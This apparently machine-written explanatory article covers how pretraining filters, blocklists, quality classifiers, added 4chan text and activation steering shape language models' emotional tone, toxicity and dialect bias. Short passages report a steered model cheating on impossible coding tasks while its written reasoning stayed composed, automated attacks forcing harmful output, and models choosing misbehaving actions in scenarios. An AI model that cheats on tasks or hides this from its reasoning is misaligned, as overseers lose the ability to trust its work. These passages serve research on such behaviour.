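# How filtering and synthetic textbook data in pretraining affect a language model's emotional register

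## How the choice of training text reaches a model's emotional tone

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, whether a recipe or a quarrel. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant with a consistent manner.

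A language model learns about emotion during pretraining, even if its developers don't intend it to, because this helps it predict text. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that an angry customer and a satisfied one write different messages, and a model that cannot tell the two apart will predict both badly. Developers usually choose training text for reasons that have little to do with emotion, such as keeping out slurs or raising exam scores, but their choices determine which emotional writing a model sees and how much. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests that pretraining data could strongly affect a model's emotional responses.

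A model's emotional register is the range and intensity of the emotions its text expresses. It consists of a default tone, the emotions that appear when the prompt does not ask for any, and a reachable range, the emotions the model can express convincingly when the prompt calls for them. Recognition, the ability to identify an emotion or a verbal attack in text the model reads, is separate. A model might write blandly by default but still produce a savage divorce letter on request and correctly label fury in other people's writing. A change to the training text can damage one of these abilities without damaging the others.

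Post-training makes it hard to tell how pretraining affected a finished assistant. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of the open models Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. They cut short 20 strongly frustrated replies by Gemma, had another model paraphrase the fragments to remove Gemma's style, and had every model write 50 continuations of each. Fragments cut 20 tokens into the reply were neutral, so any frustration that followed came from the model, which indicates its default tone. Fragments cut at the first emotional words gave the model a mood to continue, which is closer to testing the range of tones it can produce. From neutral openings, post-trained Gemma produced strongly frustrated text in 6% of continuations, its base model in 2%, and post-trained Qwen and OLMo in 0%.

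The base models had similar frustration scores. On a scale from 0 to 10, none averaged above 1.5 on number puzzles, and the averages on text questions ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo. Since three developers each assembled their own corpora, this similarity should slightly lower expectations of how much the choice of training text affects a base model's emotional tone. But the experiment didn't vary the corpora one choice at a time, and 20 fragments about frustration are weak evidence about grief or joy.

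### Four operations on a corpus

Before training, developers can remove, select, rewrite or add text. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides data selection into two components. A utility function scores each document, for instance by its likelihood of being a Wikipedia article. A selection mechanism then uses the scores to determine which documents to keep, for instance by keeping every document that scores above 0.9 or by keeping each document with a probability equal to its score.

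Removal starts from a definition of what is bad and lets everything else through. C4, a widely used corpus of cleaned web pages, is a good example, because its makers dropped every page that contained any word from a list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) gives 395 million documents for C4 without this blocklist and 365 million with it. The tokens fell faster, from 198 billion to 156 billion, so the lost pages must have averaged about 1,400 tokens against about 430 for the survivors. (A long page has more chances to contain a listed word.)

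Selection filters keep documents that fit a definition of good text. Developers train a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by their resemblance to a reference set such as Wikipedia and books, and keep the high scorers. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) calls these filters "positively-defined" and filters that remove unwanted text "negatively-defined". The difference matters for emotion because a private diary that would pass an obscenity filter may well be rejected for not resembling an encyclopedia.

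Rewriting changes the words inside a document. At its mildest, it strips out leftover HTML tags. At its strongest, a generator model (a language model that produces training text) restates whole pages in its own prose. Adding covers upsampling, where developers repeat text of a favoured kind or bring in more of it, and synthetic textbook data, which is lesson-like text from a generator model. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes mixing real and synthetic text as a growing trend and connects it with the worry that good human text will run out.

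Wang and colleagues report that pipelines usually filter for quality, then remove duplicates, then filter for toxicity. *OLMo* (2024) describes a pipeline that filtered its model's training text by language, quality and content, removed duplicates, and then mixed text from several sources.

### The arithmetic of a filter

For removal and selection, the effect on the corpus is easy to compute. Write p(x) for the share of document x in the raw corpus and a(x) for the chance that the filter keeps it. The share of x after filtering is

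q(x) = p(x)a(x) / Σ p(x)a(x)

where the sum runs over all documents and simply makes the new shares add up to one. The same formula works for whole categories of document if a(x) stands for the average chance within the category.

In an invented example, a corpus holds 1,000 documents, of which 50 are angry, 100 sad and 850 neutral. A filter keeps 20% of the angry ones, 50% of the sad ones and 80% of the neutral ones.

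| Emotion | Documents before | Share before | Keep rate | Documents after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 50 | 5% | 20% | 10 | about 1.4% |
| Sad | 100 | 10% | 50% | 50 | about 6.8% |
| Neutral | 850 | 85% | 80% | 680 | about 91.9% |

The filter discards only about a quarter of the corpus, yet angry documents fall from one in 20 to one in 74. Neutral text gains share even though the filter discards 170 neutral documents. The emotional mix depends on the ratio between the keep rates, not their level. This filter keeps neutral text at four times the rate of angry text, so the ratio of angry to neutral documents falls by the same factor, from 1:17 to 1:68. A filter that discarded 80% of every category would leave the mix unchanged.

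Keep rates also multiply across the filters in a pipeline. If a second filter had the same rates and acted independently of the first, the ratio would fall to 1:272. Several mild filters in a row can therefore remove more angry text than any single developer would have approved as a deliberate policy.

### Where the formula stops

A model's behaviour depends on more than each emotion's overall share of the corpus. Suppose the keep rate depends only on the emotion, so that every angry document has the same 20% chance of survival. Then a(x) is constant among the angry documents and cancels. Rants, threats and icy letters keep their old shares of the angry text, apart from random variation, and the text of each surviving document is unchanged. A base model trained on this corpus sees angry text less often, so its default tone should be calmer. It still learns what anger sounds like from real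 examples, and an angry prompt may still elicit it. There may be plenty of text to learn from, since 1.4% of a corpus the size of C4 would be about two billion tokens.

Suppose the 50 angry documents consist of 40 rants and 10 composed letters of complaint, and the filter keeps all of the letters and none of the rants. It still keeps 20% of the anger, so the numbers in the table stay the same, but the model now has only composed anger to learn from. A filter that depends on style as well as emotion can cause this change without affecting the emotion counts, so an audit that only counts emotions would miss it.

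The formula doesn't cover rewriting or adding text, because a document absent from the raw corpus has p(x) = 0 and no keep rate can raise that. When a generator model rewrites a customer's rant as a measured summary, the summary replaces the rant, and its tone depends on the generator and the instructions it was given. The summary may still describe the customer as furious. Training on such text could plausibly teach a model to name fury without teaching it to sound furious. The model would then still recognize the emotion but be able to write in a narrower range of tones.

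There is evidence for the distinction between default tone, reachable range and recognition, but it concerns toxicity. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, a mixed corpus of web pages, books, papers and code, with and without a toxicity filter. The strictest filter left 60% of the data. They drew 25 continuations for each prompt and estimated how often a prompt led to at least one toxic continuation. This figure fell from 44.4% to 31.4% for harmless prompts and from 88.9% to 78.5% for toxic ones. The score on one test of recognising offensive statements fell from 90.7 to 88.4, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect.

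So the filter seems to have changed unprompted behaviour most, prompted behaviour less and recognition least. Some of the gap between harmless and toxic prompts probably comes from the method of counting, since a rate over 25 attempts can't rise much further once it nears 100%. Prompts within a set vary in how provoking they are, but if they were all equal, and one toxic continuation in 25 were enough to count, the figures would correspond to single-continuation rates of roughly 2.3% falling to 1.5% for harmless prompts and 8.4% falling to 6.0% for toxic ones. Those drops, about 36% and 29%, are much closer to each other than the drops in the original figures. Before the recognition test, the researchers trained each model further on labelled examples, which may have restored some of the recognition ability lost to filtering.

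### Measuring emotion in text

The crudest way to measure emotion itself is with a word list. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) uses the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links single words to emotions, and divides the number of words for an emotion by the number of eligible words in a corpus. By this measure, BabyLM, a small corpus for child-like language learning, was more emotional than the corpora it was compared with, especially in joy and surprise. A weakness of counting single words is that "not happy" counts as happy.

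Sentiment scores rate a text from negative to positive. They take little compute, and Longpre and colleagues calculated one for their documents as a feature separate from toxicity. These scores are too coarse to measure emotional register, because rage and grief both score as negative.

Emotion classifiers choose among named emotions instead. A typical one, in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025), sorts sentences into six basic emotions plus neutral. Researchers can run such a tool on a corpus, as in *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023), which covers Wikipedia, BookCorpus and parts of WebText and C4, or on a model's output, as in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2026). In the 2026 study, the model's default tone across 80 plain questions, half factual and half subjective, was joyful to neutral.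 When the prompts asked for emotion, the score depended heavily on the wording. It was 0.697 with hand-written reasoning texts in the prompt and 0.533 with generic examples from an existing dataset. A low score for the range of emotion a model can express may therefore be due to the prompt.

Researchers can also use a language model to score responses. Soligo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to assign frustration scores, and GPT-5-mini's scores were within one point of Claude's on 78% of a sample of 260 responses. This is decent agreement between the two models, but it doesn't establish that human readers would agree with either.

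A model's answers to a personality questionnaire are a loose guide to how its prose sounds, because a narcissist can still write warmly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports questionnaire scores for the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) in base and post-trained models, and finds that post-training lowered them in every model.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) examines internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Hollowell fed 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions to the base version of Gemma 2 27B. He computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the activations over its stories, subtracting the average over all emotions, and removing patterns that also occur in neutral dialogue. The main direction of variation among these vectors had a correlation of 0.72 with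 human ratings of pleasantness, so a good deal of emotional structure exists before any post-training. The correlation for arousal reached 0.67, but only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, and Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Claude wrote the stories, so the vectors capture how Gemma represents emotion in Claude's fiction, which may not be how it represents emotion in forum posts.

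Other studies also find emotional information in base models. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that most neurons at every layer of base OLMo 2 could separate one emotion from the rest. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that post-training in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reorganised emotional information that the base model already detected, although a Gemma model showed cleaner grouping before post-training than after it. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained small classifiers, or probes, on the models' activations. A probe on the base version of the smallest Qwen3 model picked the right one of seven labels 69% of the time, compared with 51% when the model was prompted for the answer. They conclude that post-training sharpens the signal, but their LLaMA probes were less accurate after post-training when given plain text without chat formatting (76.1%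 before and 73.7% after, for the 8-billion-parameter model).

These internal measures mostly concern recognition, and a model may represent an emotion without ever expressing it. In Anthropic's experiments, researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more on impossible coding tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed. It is also uncertain whether a probe detects emotion itself. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed emotion directions from two small Qwen models. This reduced accuracy on tweet sentiment by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random directions did, but they do not claim that the mechanism is uniquely emotional.

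### Why toxicity is a poor stand-in

Most experiments on pretraining data measured toxicity instead of using any of these instruments. Wang and colleagues quote a definition of toxicity that covers "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" that might drive someone out of a discussion. The usual tool is the Perspective API, a classifier trained on online forum comments that annotators marked for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. Longpre and colleagues note that the classifier also flags some neutral text.

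Very little human emotion is toxic. Grief, fear before an operation and tenderness towards a child are not, and contempt can be polite. People also swear from delight. A fall in toxic output is evidence about insults, threats and obscenity, and so about hostile expressions of anger and disgust, but it does not establish whether the model has become calmer, sadder or flatter.

A toxicity filter can affect emotions it does not target, because it usually removes whole documents. Longpre and colleagues found that books were the most toxic part of the Pile and also among the parts their quality classifier rated highest. A filter that rejects a novel for one obscene quarrel also removes its deathbed scene and love letters, and a toxicity score would not reflect that loss.

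## Toxicity filters on web text: what they remove and what models lose

The blocklist used to filter C4 began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Its entries include "porn", "sex" and slurs. A blocklist is sensible for autocomplete, where a false match removes only one suggestion. C4's makers applied it to whole web pages, so it removes a long memoir that uses the word "sex" once, along with the pornography, but keeps an elaborately contemptuous page that contains no listed word. T5, a model trained on C4, has to build the word "sex" from the tokens "s" and "ex" because its vocabulary comes from the cleaned corpus.

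A classifier gives each page a score instead, and the developer removes pages that score above a chosen threshold. Perspective API scores run from 0 to 1 and estimate how likely a text is to be toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a text scoring 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but isn't necessarily more abusive. A classifier can keep a page that has a single swear word and remove a page of insults that contains no word on a blocklist.

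Toxicity thresholds don't carry over well from one corpus to another. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, a threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the blocklist. Welbl and colleagues report that only 0.6% of documents in the blocklisted version score that high, presumably because the blocklist had already removed many of the high scorers.

### Whose pages the blocklist removed

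*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* grouped 100,000 of the discarded pages by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Among the identity terms the researchers checked, words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal. They also read a sample of removed pages and classed 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" as non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

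The differences between dialects were larger. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in the remaining category. This reduced the ratio of African American English pages to White-aligned English pages by 38%. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4's documents.

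These rates depend on a dialect classifier trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data, and there is good reason to doubt its labels. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American Language (the paper's term for the same variety) read 1,054 texts that the classifier had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% therefore describes pages that the classifier labeled African American English, many of which are junk.

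The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size. Deas and colleagues also used a detector for grammatical constructions, such as the missing "is" in "he at home", and every construction it covered became rarer after blocklist filtering.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, which use models to score text for language, toxicity or quality. On web pages, 13 of the 16 gave lower average scores to African American Language than to White Mainstream English, which means they were more likely to discard it. A second test compared transcribed conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics in African American Language. Eleven filters scored the conversations higher than the tweets and lyrics, and 12 scored tweets higher than lyrics. The researchers compared average scores without applying a cutoff, so the results don't show how many pages would be lost. The results also cover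 language and quality filters, not only toxicity filters.

The old blocklist also removed lyrics disproportionately. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 documents in the dialect before the blocklist and 280,604 after, a loss of 37%. The share that overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics fell from nearly 15% to 12%, which implies that the blocklist removed roughly half of the documents containing lyrics.

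### The emotional writing that goes with them

None of these researchers measured emotion, so every claim about lost emotional writing is an inference. Some of these inferences are nearly certain because they follow from the filtering rule. The rule removes any page containing the word "sex", whether it is erotica, a couple's account of their marriage or a survivor's account of abuse, though the number of such pages is unknown.

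The evidence that filtering removed emotional writing is less direct for song lyrics. The blocklist removed lyrics at a high rate, and lyrics often express longing, grief, bravado or rage, but nobody recorded which of these the removed songs expressed. The evidence is weaker still for the medical and infant-care pages. Some probably expressed a patient's fear or a parent's tenderness, but many must have been plain advice.

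Swearing is harder to assign to an emotion. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* points out that impoliteness can build relationships, and that the meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who uses it. A filter that matches words can't distinguish a friend's obscene congratulations from a stranger's obscene threat, so it removes both.

Plenty of hostile text survives the blocklist. According to the same study, people can express hatred through innuendo without using any listed word. Deas and colleagues' three readers rated 28.9% of the dialect texts remaining in C4 as inappropriate for a model to generate, though they agreed very little on this question. Many of these texts contained misspelled or asterisked versions of listed words. The blocklist therefore selects by style as well as by emotion, and a larger share of the anger left in the corpus is probably polite or oddly spelled.

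### What stricter filtering did to models

Longpre and colleagues ran the same filtering experiment on C4 as on the Pile, with five thresholds and C4's original word list. They also tried an inverse filter, which discards the *least* toxic pages, those scoring below 0.06. The table shows their C4 results as percentage changes from the model trained on unfiltered text. Toxic generation averages three measures of how often a model produced toxic continuations, and toxicity identification averages four tests of recognising offensive or hateful text.

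| Pages removed from C4 | Data left | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
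| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation and lowered the score for identifying toxic text by about 5%. The word list had intermediate effects, reducing toxic generation by 26% and identification by 1.8%. Question answering also declined, though Longpre and colleagues note that having less text could by itself explain this.

Most of the 5.2% drop comes from two of the four tests, both rounds of DynaHate, a collection of hateful statements that people wrote to fool classifiers, covering animosity, derogation and dehumanisation. On a scale where 50 is chance, scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 in one round and from 84.2 to 75.6 in the other. Scores on the other two tests, one of which covers subtle, implied prejudice, fell by less than two points each. On the Pile, filtering at the same threshold lowered scores by only about three points in each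 DynaHate round, so the size of the loss depends much on the corpus.

Small differences in these results are weak evidence because Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. They also report two sets of baseline scores for unfiltered C4, and on one test of offensive statements the baseline is 91.2 in the first set and 93.1 in the second. The inverse filter's score of 93.2 is clearly better than the first baseline but almost the same as the second. The steady decline in the average across five thresholds is better evidence than any single result.

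Quality filtering had the opposite effect, increasing both toxic generation and toxicity identification. Keeping the 73% of C4 that most resembled Wikipedia and books raised generation by 11% and identification by 1.2%. Keeping only the top 46% raised them by 10% and 1.8%, respectively.

Books alone don't explain the increase, although they combine high quality scores with high toxicity. Leaving them out of the Pile (7% of the data) lowered toxic generation by 6.2% and toxicity identification by 1.3%, so a filter that favours book-like prose might also let in the swearing found in books. But Longpre and colleagues found little difference in profanity between pages with high and low quality scores, and removing the highest-quality pages from C4 also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%.

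Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should protect a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining and deal with toxic output afterwards, for example through post-training. (Other researchers have since added text from the forum 4chan to a corpus on purpose.)

### Hostile text becomes harder to predict

Generation rates don't show whether a filtered model has lost the ability to write hostile text or only writes it less often. Two years earlier, Welbl and colleagues came closer to an answer by measuring how well filtered models predict hostile text written by people. They removed documents from the blocklisted C4 at three strict thresholds and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version. They then computed each model's loss, the average of −ln(p) over the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.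 A lower loss means better prediction.

| Training text | Documents kept | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| C4, scores above 0.2 removed | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| C4, scores above 0.1 removed | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| C4, scores above 0.05 removed | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| C4, smaller model (417 million parameters) | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 |

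The mildest filter, which removed 15% of the documents, barely changed the model's loss on ordinary text but raised its loss on toxic text by 0.54. Since e^−0.54 is about 0.58, the model gave each token of toxic text, in the geometric mean, 58% of the probability it would have given without the filter. For the least toxic text, the figure is 97%. Most of the increase in loss on toxic text had already occurred at this level of filtering.

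The smaller model helps to separate this from a general loss of ability. It was worse than the full-sized unfiltered model by similar amounts on the least and most toxic text (0.25 and 0.29). The most heavily filtered model was worse by 0.17 on the least toxic text but by 0.90 on the most toxic, a difference that a general loss of ability doesn't explain.

Loss on toxic text is the closest measure of reachable range in these experiments, and it supports the view that filtering narrows the hostile end of that range. It doesn't show how much of the narrowing is emotional, because a few very improbable slurs and obscenities could raise the average loss considerably even if the model predicted the rest of an angry paragraph as well as before. The hostile end also remains reachable. When Welbl and colleagues drew 25 short continuations for each toxic prompt, the most heavily filtered model still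 produced at least one toxic continuation for 41% of the prompts, down from 87%. For harmless prompts the share fell from 44% to 17%, and with no prompt it fell from 16% to 4%.

Human raters confirmed that filtered models were less toxic, but they also found that, after strong detoxification, most of the continuations Perspective scored as very likely toxic were false alarms. Of the most heavily filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", so at very low rates of toxicity the automatic score partly measures which people a model mentions.

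Welbl and colleagues also found that filtering made models worse at recognizing toxicity. They trained a simple toxicity classifier on each model's internal representations. Its F1 score, which combines how many toxic texts it catches with how often the texts it flags are toxic, dropped from 0.78 to 0.73 under the strictest filter. Longpre and colleagues found a modest loss too, using the rather different method of training their models further, which makes the result more credible.

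### Dialects and identity terms

The skew in what filters remove also appears in models trained on the filtered text. In Welbl and colleagues' experiments, filtering raised the loss more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, even though the unfiltered model already had a higher loss on the African American English tweets (5.53 against 4.77). On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model did equally well with women and men, but models trained on filtered text did worse with women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss without filtering and the largest increase with it.

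Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with GPT-2. They detoxified the model after pretraining, using four methods that included further training on harmless comments and discarding toxic outputs, so they didn't test pretraining filters. One method, which shifts the model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text, multiplied perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another method has an adjustable strength. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on White-aligned English with this method switched off, and almost 400 times as great at high strength.

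Crowdworkers compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original model, and found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more when the prompt was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions the minorities it targets, so classifiers learn to associate both the dialect and the identity terms with toxicity. A pretraining filter built on a classifier with this bias would probably pass it on. Xu and colleagues also expect similar failures when developers control the *sentiment* of a model's text, because sentiment datasets also have racial biases.

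The losses in emotional register are therefore probably uneven across speakers as well as across emotions. A model that predicts a dialect badly will probably also be bad at the jokes, endearments and complaints written in it, including those that no filter would remove. Neither study tested this directly.

### Anger, contempt and the untested emotions

The recognition tests in these experiments measure how well a model identifies offensive, hateful or toxic text, not how well it identifies what the writer felt. But derogation and dehumanisation are close to contempt, and insults and threats often come from anger, so it is reasonable to expect a heavily filtered model to be somewhat worse at detecting contempt and anger. The DynaHate results suggest that the loss would be greatest where a writer has tried to disguise the hostility. Anger without abuse, such as a firm letter about a late refund,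 mostly passes through a toxicity filter, so there is less reason to expect a model to misread it.

The size of the effect today is harder to estimate. The models in these experiments date from 2021 and 2023, had around 1.5 billion parameters, and lost a few points on most tests. A much larger model, trained on far more text, might learn to recognise contempt from the examples the filter misses. It might also have a bigger gap if its developers combine several filters.

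These results don't show how toxicity filtering affects a model's handling of sadness or joy. No test required a model to recognise a sad or joyful text, and none of the filters selected for either emotion. Sad writing would make up a smaller share of the corpus if the discarded songs and accounts of abuse were sadder than the rest, and a larger share if the filter mainly removed jeering and pornography. The loss on the least toxic text couldn't reveal either change, because it averages over texts as different as obituaries and car manuals.

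## Training on 4chan text and then steering away from it

Longpre and colleagues advised developers to keep toxic text in pretraining and deal with toxic output afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text. They pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the corpora grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

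The posts came from /pol/, a 4chan board that *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes as notorious for racist, sexist and often obscene remarks. C4 was already filtered with a blocklist, so the experiment compares a filtered corpus with the same corpus plus concentrated abuse. It doesn't show how training on ordinary unfiltered web text would affect a model.

Li and colleagues expected the extra text to make the base model more toxic, but also to make the toxicity easier to remove later.

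### How steering works

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of a model's activations. To find a direction for toxicity, researchers train a probe to tell the activations for toxic texts from those for harmless ones. To make the output less toxic, they subtract that direction while the model generates text:

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the toxicity direction (a vector of length one) and α is the steering strength. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so a developer can turn it up, down or off.

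However, v may overlap with the directions for other concepts. If u is the direction for some harmless concept, steering changes the model's activation along u from h·u to h·u − α(v·u). The harmless concept is unaffected if the two directions are perpendicular, since v·u is then zero, but if v·u is 0.8, it loses 80% as much as toxicity does. Some overlap is unavoidable because a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

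Li and colleagues argue that the training data affects which concepts overlap most. If a concept is rare, confusing it with another raises the training loss only slightly, so the two can end up with similar directions. With more examples, the confusion raises the loss more, and the directions move apart. Subtracting the toxicity direction should then do less damage to everything else.

### The toy experiment

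They first tried this on networks small enough to measure. Three artificial sources each generated four distinct sequences, giving 12 patterns to learn, but the networks had only four internal dimensions. The researchers defined the entanglement of pattern i as its greatest overlap with any other pattern:

E(i) = max |v(i)·v(j)|, over all j ≠ i

A pattern scores 0 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if its direction is the same as another's or exactly opposite to it. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the most entangled pattern must score at least about 0.43, however the network arranges them.

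The researchers then made one source rarer than the other two and trained ten networks on each mixture. Patterns from the common sources had an average entanglement of around 0.8. Patterns from the rare source had higher entanglement, which fell towards that level as the source supplied more of the data.

This result supports the first half of the argument, at least for tiny networks. But the rare patterns caught up with the common ones, and the result gives no evidence that even more data would make them worse.

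### What the probes found

Li and colleagues trained a probe on each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The probes classified 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups with human toxicity ratings. On average, they were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on C4 alone. But the model trained with 4chan text had more heads with very accurate probes, and those are the heads a developer would want to steer.

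They also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. By their count, about six were toxic for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid", "worst" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews". The direction learned from /pol/ therefore seems to partly reflect whom the board attacks, and subtracting it could push a model away from harmless text about Jewish people.

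Neither test measured entanglement. A probe can be very accurate even if its direction overlaps with several harmless concepts, so the claim about cleaner directions remains an inference for a real language model.

### Toxicity before and after intervention

To measure toxic output, the researchers sampled 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished texts designed to draw out toxic continuations. They scored the models' continuations from 0 to 100 with the Perspective API. They tried a prompt asking for respectful, unbiased text and steered 30 attention heads at three strengths. The table compares the clean model with the model trained on 10% 4chan text. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, and lower values are better throughout.

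| Intervention | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
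| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without intervention, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With the same prompt or the same steering strength, it was less toxic on both tests. Prompting gives the simplest comparison because both models ended up with the same loss. With prompting, the 4chan model scored about three points lower on ToxiGen and six points lower on RealToxicityPrompts.

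Steering is harder to judge, because the same strength raises loss by different amounts in the two models. Strong steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.28 and the 4chan model's by 0.61, and the larger increase multiplies perplexity by about 1.8. Comparing settings with similar losses is fairer. On ToxiGen the 4chan model still does much better, because weak steering lowered its score to 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model's score fell only to 19.82 at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, however, medium steering of the 4chan model (14.28 at 2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (13.33 at 2.88) give similar results. The texts for the probes also came from ToxiGen, which may have helped steering on ToxiGen prompts.

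The explanation also doesn't easily account for the rising loss. If the 4chan model has a cleaner toxicity direction, subtracting it should do less damage, but medium and strong steering raised the loss about twice as much as in the model trained without 4chan text. Perhaps the same nominal strength moves the 4chan model's activations further.

The 4chan model may respond so well for another reason. Posts on /pol/ have their own slang and format, so the model may have learned two sharply different kinds of text, and a request for respectful writing may switch it from one to the other. Toxicity would then be easy to remove because it was tied to a recognisable style.

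### Where the benefit stops

On ToxiGen, toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and the toy experiment gives no reason to expect it. They chose the 10% model for their main comparison because it did best after steering, which probably makes the results look slightly better than a fresh test would. They warn that the best share will differ for other models.

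Ordinary post-training showed a similar pattern, but the benefit varied a lot. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, the clean model scored 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts and the 10% model scored 13.02, with nearly equal losses. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, the scores were 28.00 and 25.78.

The added text did little harm to general ability. With equal numbers of training tokens, the clean model scored 31.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, and the 10% model scored 32.1%. The researchers also ran an automated attack that searches for prompts that force harmful output. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests to the clean model and 38.5% of 200 to the 10% model, a difference of 15 requests that could be chance. Without steering, it succeeded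 at least 80% of the time on both.

### Later experiments

No independent group seems to have repeated the 4chan experiment. The closest parallel is *Alignment Pretraining*, which studied AI misbehaviour instead of toxicity. It trained models of 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action in thousands of scenarios. When synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems made up about 1% of the data throughout pretraining, the base model chose the misbehaving action 51% of the time, compared with 45% without those documents. After identical post-training, the model trained on the documents chose it less often than the model trained without them (27% compared with 35%).

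When the researchers added such documents only near the end of base training, the post-trained models chose badly about 45% of the time. Early exposure therefore seems to help and late exposure to hurt, although the models exposed late also saw about a tenth as many of the documents. Removing text about AI from the corpus also helped slightly (31%). The researchers ran each condition once.

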